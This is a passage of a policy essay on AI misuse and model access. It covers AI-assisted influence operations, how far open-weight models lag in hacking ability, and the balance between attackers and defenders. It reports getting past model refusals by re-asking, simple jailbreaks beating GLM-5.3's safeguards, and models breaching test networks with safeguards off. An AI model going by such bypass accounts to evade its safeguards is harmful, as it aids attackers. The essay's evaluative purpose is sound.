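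A campaign's effect depends heavily on how many voters pay attention. If one voter in 200 sat through a conversation that moved support by 21 points, national support would move by roughly a tenth of a point. If the effect then faded as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, less than a fifth of that would remain some months later. A shift that small could still decide a very close election, but so could many other things that campaigns do.

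Cost estimates support the same conclusion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest given that chatbots generate text for almost nothing. Most of the money presumably goes on reaching voters, which a better model doesn't make much cheaper.

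### What real campaigns have done

Every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use models that out-argue champion debaters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that we should therefore expect to see the effects, but that there is no evidence of them outside experiments. Covert persuasion is hard to observe, so the lack of evidence doesn't establish that it isn't happening. But researchers have followed several operations that use AI, and can describe what the operators used it for and how far their stories spread.

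#### CopyCop

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) counted twelve sites with names like the Miami Chronicle and more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. The operators took articles from real outlets and had a language model rewrite them with a political slant. More than 90 articles still contained the instruction to take a conservative stance against the "liberal policies of the Macron administration". Recorded Future concluded from such traces that the network was very likely using OpenAI's models.

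By 2025 the network had apparently switched to running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers, according to evidence in Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. The Washington Post and the US Treasury say that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers. The operators most likely used models with 8 billion weights, about the size of the one that Hackenburg and colleagues brought level with GPT-4o. The network set up more than 300 websites that year and added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages.

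We don't know whether refusals or bans drove CopyCop away from OpenAI. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, has complained of Western bias in the available models. But the switch had no visible effect on the network's output, and it is a clear example of the substitution that should be difficult under premise A3.

CopyCop's output did not translate directly into influence. Recorded Future found that only six of 35 new sites aimed at Americans had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The rest republished rewritten news, apparently to make the network look credible. In 2024, Recorded Future had already traced the network's growing engagement to targeted, human-written articles. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought a former home of King Charles for £20 million. A social media post about it got more than 250,000 views in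 a day, with help from accounts linked to other Russian operations.

#### The campaigns OpenAI banned

Investigators often measure an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels. At the lowest two, a story mostly stays within the communities where the operators planted it. At the third, it spreads among real users on several platforms, and at the fourth, mainstream media pick it up. At the fifth, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and at the sixth, it leads to a change of policy or a risk of violence.

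The Decoder reported that when OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in 2024, none had got past the second level. According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories now routinely reach the third and fourth levels and have occasionally reached the fifth. So some operations that use AI do reach a large audience.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a supposed research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that the centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The original research they did in good faith made up much of what the centre published.

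According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the Russian operation at the fifth level, the highest of any it has disrupted. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to make fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with its models. The farthest-reaching operation OpenAI has caught seems to have depended on a front organisation and its unsuspecting employees, which makes it weaker support for A1 than it first appears.

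The Iranian group relied more on AI. It invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported. It also produced social media comments in bulk. Campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to OpenAI's comparison in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), but an editor still has to accept an article written by a model.

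OpenAI had seen the same pattern before. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes how ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, were used to write batches of comments that then appeared on X and Telegram under supposedly unrelated names. Impact depended more on the social media accounts' reach and coordination than on the AI-written content, according to Digital Watch's summary of the findings, *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*.

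These measurements show how far a story spread, but not how many people believed it. Some of the claims of success also come from the operators' own reports to their bosses, which the operators presumably had an incentive to exaggerate.

### What bans and monitoring still achieve

A defender of limits can accept all of this and reply that bans still make an operation harder to run and easier to expose. The evidence that they make it harder to run is mixed. Recorded Future thinks that local, uncensored models hamper CopyCop, because removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. One of the network's supposed exclusives ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". But CopyCop's sites contained the same kind of blunder when it used OpenAI's models, so careless editing may explain more than the choice of model.

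Banned operators also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. In a Chinese case from the February 2026 report, ChatGPT refused some requests, but related efforts continued with other tools, according to Digital Watch. Bans seem to be only an inconvenience for state-funded groups.

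A better reason for monitoring is that it exposes operations. Because the Russian operators in Latin America typed their internal reports into ChatGPT, OpenAI could see what they were doing, including campaigns that, according to NPR, nobody had previously attributed to Russia. In August 2026, OpenAI described an investigation that began with some AI-written posts and led to a much larger Russian operation, with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The operation had reached fairly small audiences by the time OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) exposed a Chinese network secretly campaigning against new data centres in the United States.

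But this benefit depends on the operators choosing a monitored model. They presumably choose ChatGPT because it is good, cheap and available to almost anyone. If OpenAI offered its best models only to a vetted few, the same people would use something else and investigators would lose sight of them. The record on exposure therefore supports making closed models widely available and monitoring their use, much as Saxe recommends for cybersecurity, and gives little support to keeping capable models from the public.

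### How far this supports limits on the strongest models

A1 is true of disinformation in a weak sense. More people can now produce convincing propaganda, in more languages and at lower cost, and a chatbot with a willing listener can change opinions better than an expert can. But the marginal risk from the strongest models looks small. Operators already have models that write well enough, and those models cannot be recalled. Operators mostly lack an audience, and a stronger model does little to provide one. If the next frontier model were withheld, CopyCop would still have Llama, its websites and its influencers.

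Two developments could change this. One is that people may discuss politics with chatbots more often. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite from Anthropic. If those shares rose sharply, the companies that run the chatbots would gain the most influence. Limiting everyone else's access would not reduce that influence and might increase it.

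The other is that AI agents may learn to build audiences by running thousands of believable accounts for months and making friends before they mention politics. The Chinese studio with the fake dating profiles came close to this, although its users had come looking for conversation. If only the strongest models could do this with people who weren't looking for conversation, the case for restricting those models would be much stronger. An operation whose reach grew because it moved to a better model would be evidence of this, but none of the campaigns described here fits that description.

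## Whether refused users can get the capability elsewhere

CopyCop could switch from OpenAI's models to Llama with no visible loss because rewriting a news story doesn't take a very good model. Breaking into a company's network requires a better one, or did until recently. Premise A3, that refused users cannot easily get the same capability elsewhere, could therefore fail for propaganda and still hold for hacking. How well it holds for hacking depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the ones companies keep on their own servers.

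### What a limit is worth

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for judging a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. An analyst names a specific threat, then works out how large the risk is without the model and which defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence of what the model adds, assesses how easily defenders could deal with the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to open-weight models, they found the research on cyberattacks and bioweapons insufficient to say how large the marginal risk was.

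A limit on a model prevents only the damage that refused users couldn't do with another model. Suppose a criminal group could do 100 units of damage with a frontier model and 80 with the best model it can download. A perfectly enforced limit on the frontier model would then prevent 20 units. If an open-weight model catches up, the limit no longer prevents any damage, but the company still pays for monitoring and honest customers still face refusals.

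Researchers mostly measure models' ability because nobody can measure the damage in advance. They count the months until an open-weight model matches a closed model's earlier score on a test. This is an imperfect substitute because an attacker only needs a model good enough for a particular job, which may be well short of the frontier.

### The gap in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

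AISI first tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require over ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.AI) released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second kind of test used simulated company networks. In one network, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks.

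Switching to an open-weight model would also have saved a refused user money. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was weaker at attacking. DeepSeek's model refused a few of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

#### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested the model. Their main test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.

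The most serious result in this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

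The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so a member of the public would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest. The network also had no defenders, and the builders had deliberately left a way through it. Even so, the results are fairly good evidence for A3 as of July, when someone who needed a complete attack on a modern browser could not simply switch to Kimi K3.

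#### The autumn models

That changed within about two months. In September, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model with this ability five months earlier. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in making open rivals look dangerous, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Using a broader index, Barry found a slightly longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

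Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on a new set of simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the smallest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. With so few attempts, these differences mean little, and the two models are probably about equal.

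Less than five months after Mythos 5 appeared, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that was equally good at attacks, refused none of AISI's tasks, and cost about $42 per successful attack. Anthropic's tiered access still lets the company see what vetted Mythos users do, but it no longer keeps this level of ability from anyone else.

Closed models have also improved, so the gap between them and open models hasn't necessarily disappeared. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the abilities available to everyone have improved.

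### The gap in general ability

In most other work, open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between the first time a public closed model reached a given score on a general index and the release of each major open-weight model that scored no higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, was 130. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind in 2024, so the gap hasn't shrunk steadily.

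For users of an open-weight model, the gap is smallest on release day. By 3 December, it had grown from 64 days to 93 as closed models advanced. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. Its estimate the previous October was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. But AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

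Anyone who has the weights also needs hardware that can run them. Woodward and Rogoyski give Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An attacker can rent the hardware from a cloud company, but the company might notice. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within about a year. The delay is therefore a few months for a state or a well-funded gang, and perhaps a year for a lone attacker who wants to run the model at home.

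### How distillation and chips move the gap

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). On those figures alone, we might expect Chinese developers to be further behind than they are.

Distillation is part of the explanation. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to repeat the expensive trial and error of finding out which answers are good. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei said that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If he is right, the gap depends partly on how well American companies stop the copying. Alibaba's quick recovery from losing nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that their record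 is poor.

Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than in general, as The Decoder suggested. Closed models often refuse to write attacks, so their answers contain little of that skill to copy. If this is correct, a classifier that blocks hacking requests also slows the spread of hacking ability to other developers' models.

The autumn was a rough test of how much Chinese developers need distillation. American companies tightened their defences against it, and for about two months no Chinese company released an important new flagship. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) noted in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many people took this as proof that Chinese models had depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the leading American models. She Zongming treats it as a counterexample, and Moonshot credits Kimi K3's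 progress to its own design changes. But Moonshot could have been using answers it had collected earlier from American models, or getting new ones through undetected accounts. The episode counts against the strong claim that Chinese developers can only copy, but it is little evidence of how much copying helps.

Chip controls work more slowly. They limit how many large models a country can train and how many copies it can run, but they do nothing about a model that already exists. They also affect only some developers. On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, refused users would still have a substitute about three months older than the one they have now.

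### The July 2026 dispute

Kimi K3 alarmed Washington because it came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. Other reports said some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

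On 24 July, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which now has more than 250 signatories. They include Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and SpaceX, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and non-profits such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business.

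The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, factories and small firms use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They think attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They accept that unlawful distillation of closed models is a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal remedies because distillation is also an ordinary and useful technique.

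Amodei replied on Monday 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. His main argument was that a ban on use by American businesses would not reduce attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang would keep its copy of Kimi K3 even if a hospital's lawyers made the hospital delete its own. He also said that his greatest fear, an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, has nothing to do with open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military.

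He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he admitted that a ban would shield American AI companies, including his own, from competition. He disputed the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. Instead of a ban, he proposed stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

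The two sides therefore disagreed less than the publicity suggested. Neither wanted the ban, and both accepted some action against unlawful copying. Amodei's argument against the ban is convincing on misuse, but in making it he effectively admits that A3 fails once somebody has published the weights. A government might still keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems for other reasons, such as a fear of hidden flaws, but doing so would not make hackers less capable.

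His own proposals act before anyone has trained or published the model, when a limit could still work. They would also suit Anthropic commercially, particularly the action against distillation. So far, American policy has concentrated on the models that are already easiest to oversee. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed models, but it reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

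### Two precedents

#### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States once tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners. It classed encryption software as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many values.

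US export controls on encryption failed because the knowledge was public and copying was free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the strong encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then gave up. Supporters later exported the program's source code legally by printing it in books, which volunteers overseas scanned into computers. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

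Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export versions of encryption after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found a flaw, known as FREAK, that let attackers trick them into using those versions. American websites and browsers were affected too, although the limit had been meant for foreigners.

Controlling AI before release has a better chance of working than controlling encryption did, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips, while a good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics. After release, a model's weights spread much as PGP did. Still, the encryption controls probably caused some delay, since strong encryption might have become standard in everyday products sooner without them.

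#### GPS

The US military owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice in May 2000. By then other governments had drawn conclusions from Washington's ability to degrade or deny the service whenever it chose.

The European Union built Galileo largely to avoid depending on the United States for satellite navigation. President Chirac of France warned in 2001 that Europe would otherwise become a vassal. China built BeiDou and India built a regional system, NavIC. According to accounts in both countries, there were occasions in the 1990s when they believed GPS had failed them or Washington had refused them its data. Galileo began its first services in 2016, and China completed BeiDou's global network in 2020. Although the United States had given the world free access to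 GPS, other governments wanted systems they controlled, and some spent billions of dollars on projects that took about two decades.

In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to get a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They advise these countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge.

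A country that fears losing access to Claude can download a Chinese model today, if it accepts a few months' lag and some political trouble with Washington. Europe, by contrast, waited 20 years for Galileo, its alternative to GPS. Each denial of access makes switching more attractive, so future denials will hurt less. It also sends money and users to the Chinese developers that the United States is trying to hold back.

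### Chinese policy on open models

Most of the best substitutes are Chinese, so A3 depends heavily on Beijing's policy, which could tighten. In July, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change, as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Open weights have won Chinese companies users worldwide, but people who would attack China can get them too.

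Open releases still continued into the autumn, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models, refused users elsewhere would have to rely on American or European open-weight models, and the gap would probably grow by several months. That decision, which Washington does not control, would strengthen A3 more than any ban Washington has considered.

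### How much time a limit buys

A3 is false as an absolute claim, because refused users get the same capability elsewhere, usually after four to seven months for hacking and somewhat sooner for general work. Limiting closed models therefore delays these users by about that long, and the value of the delay depends on how long the defence takes.

Suppose attackers can exploit a new capability until defenders have finished preparing for it. If preparation takes four months, delaying attackers' access by five months prevents any exposure. If it takes a year, the same delay leaves seven months of exposure. If it takes four years, as defence against a new virus might, the delay removes only about a tenth of the exposure, and restrictions would have to last far longer to do much good.

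The delay also helps only those who can use it. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But the flaws still have to be fixed, and Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. An organisation outside the programme didn't have the tool, and benefited only if its suppliers fixed their software and it installed the fixes.

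Each time a more capable closed model is released, open-weight models have to catch up again. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to match today's best closed models in 2027. If that is right, people whom OpenAI would refuse today will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra next year, and the people responsible for a network like Zero Energy have until then to make it harder to break into.

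## Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Once a capable model is available to download, defenders can use it as well as attackers. Premise B4, that broad access to powerful AI need not bring catastrophic misuse, relies largely on this, as did the signatories of July's open-weights letter. But how much each side gains from the same model depends on what it is attacking or protecting, and differs greatly between hacking and biology.

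### How the balance works

Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that the balance in hacking differs from one pair of opponents to another, because it depends on what each side stands to gain and what it has to spend. Much of the spending goes on skilled people and the organisations that manage them. She found it too simple to say, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders must guard everything. Her main example was Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders.

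The balance can also shift as both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), argued that extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples is the search for software flaws, which a simple model can illustrate. A program has N flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with N × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10% of them, the attacker can use 9. If each finds half, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90%, the number falls to 9, because the defender has fixed 90 of the flaws.

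In practice, defenders don't fix everything they find. If they fix only a share f in time, the attacker is left with N × p × (1 − fp) usable flaws. When f is 80%, the number of usable flaws rises to about 31 as tools improve, then falls to 20 once both sides find everything. In this model, the number eventually falls only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. Otherwise, better tools keep helping attackers.

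The model leaves out some advantages that defenders may have. Two sides using the same AI will tend to find the same flaws, and defenders who get the AI first can fix some of them before anyone attacks. But the model also treats all flaws as equal, even though a single serious one may be enough for an attacker to break in.

### Attacks in late 2026

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, provides the best evidence of what the strongest models can do in an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must take control of the research division's Windows systems. Both OpenAI models in the title did this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

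AISI gave the models only the goal. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier networks. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several features of the test helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services directly, which should have required breaking into other machines first. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The test shows that good design alone may no longer protect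 a network, but it doesn't show how the models would do against a team that notices them and responds.

The models still have limits on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

Most real attackers use weaker models against weaker targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs, originally written for legitimate security testing, that let a model carry out an attack by itself. They run these programs with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such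 program, Artex, in an October attack on the European Commission.

These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, but AI let them search for weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. For now, the activity is noisy and so fairly easy to detect. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

These attacks support both A1 and B4, because more people are doing harm but ordinary defences could stop most of the attacks. They give little support to limiting the strongest models, which the attackers mostly didn't need. It is still unclear what will happen when the same programs can run on a freely available model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

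### What defenders have found and fixed

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year AI Cyber Challenge that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Fixing 43 of 54 is well above the halfway mark in the model, but no business depended on the programs they were repairing.

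AI has also stopped at least one real attack before it began. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

#### Findings from Project Glasswing

The largest defensive effort, Project Glasswing, has used restricted models. It began with about 50 partners, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic's early count was 10,000 vulnerabilities. By October, the count had risen to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July alone, The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical.

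Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times greater, because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't easily check this or find out how many of the flaws the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without announcing it.

The public record for open-source software is less impressive. Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that only 217 were marked as fixed, and that only 15 of those fixes had been added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, had actually published fixes for 629 of the flaws.

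Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the 37,966 findings to maintainers, who had fixed about one in eight of those, although many of the reports were recent and some were wrong. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs its own AI scanning project, so neither is disinterested.

#### The shortage of people

Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check the findings. Outside security firms had reviewed about 6,400 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, but this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had much worse results, however. Of the 34 reports from Anthropic that he analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

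Maintainers also have to work out which reports are urgent. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. KIberblick's own project checks every finding before contacting a maintainer and includes reproducible evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. This is a small sample from an interested party, but it suggests that adding people to check a model's work helps more than expanding access to the model.

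Only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. We would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed important flaws before attackers found them, so it is weak evidence either way.

Evidence from the wider software industry is more encouraging. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most servers, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of early November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Defenders seem to have benefited somewhat from having the strongest models first.

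### Why slow patching helps attackers

A fix protects a computer only once someone installs it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out where the flaw was. AI speeds up this comparison. An organisation that installs the fix the same day is safer than before anyone found the flaw, but one that waits three months may be in more danger than if nobody had found it.

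Organisations typically took three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, according to research by the credit-rating agency Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Defenders can't let AI make every change on its own. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a September blog post in which Dave Chismon of the NCSC explained why. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences. A defender's AI has no such signal and works on systems that people are using, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve important changes, which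 takes time. The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws.

Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. He suggests automating low-risk defensive work first, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging other tasks partly by how far their effects would spread and how easily someone could reverse them.

#### Small organisations with old systems

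Small organisations with old equipment gain the least. A clinic, for example, may have an X-ray machine that runs on an operating system that no longer receives updates. A model might find a hundred flaws in it, but the manufacturer won't fix them and the clinic has no security staff to work around them. The clinic may once have been too small to be worth an expert hacker's time, but it becomes a worthwhile target when an attack costs only a few dollars.

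Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on such "trailing-edge" organisations, which face attackers strengthened by AI but can't use AI defences. This fits Slayton's argument that the balance depends on organisation as well as technology. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The clinic would benefit more from a new machine, or from disconnecting the old one from the internet, than from its own copy of a frontier model.

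### Biology

The reasoning about software flaws applies poorly to biology, Amodei's example of a field where attackers may have the advantage. A developer can fix a program once and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can immunize people against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

Covid-19 showed that the response can be slow even when the science goes well. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after trials. Making and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer. AI may speed up vaccine design considerably, but design was already the fastest step.

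Biological attacks also have slow, difficult steps. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Much laboratory skill comes from practice, and the main uncertainty is how far a model can replace that practice.

#### How much models help novices

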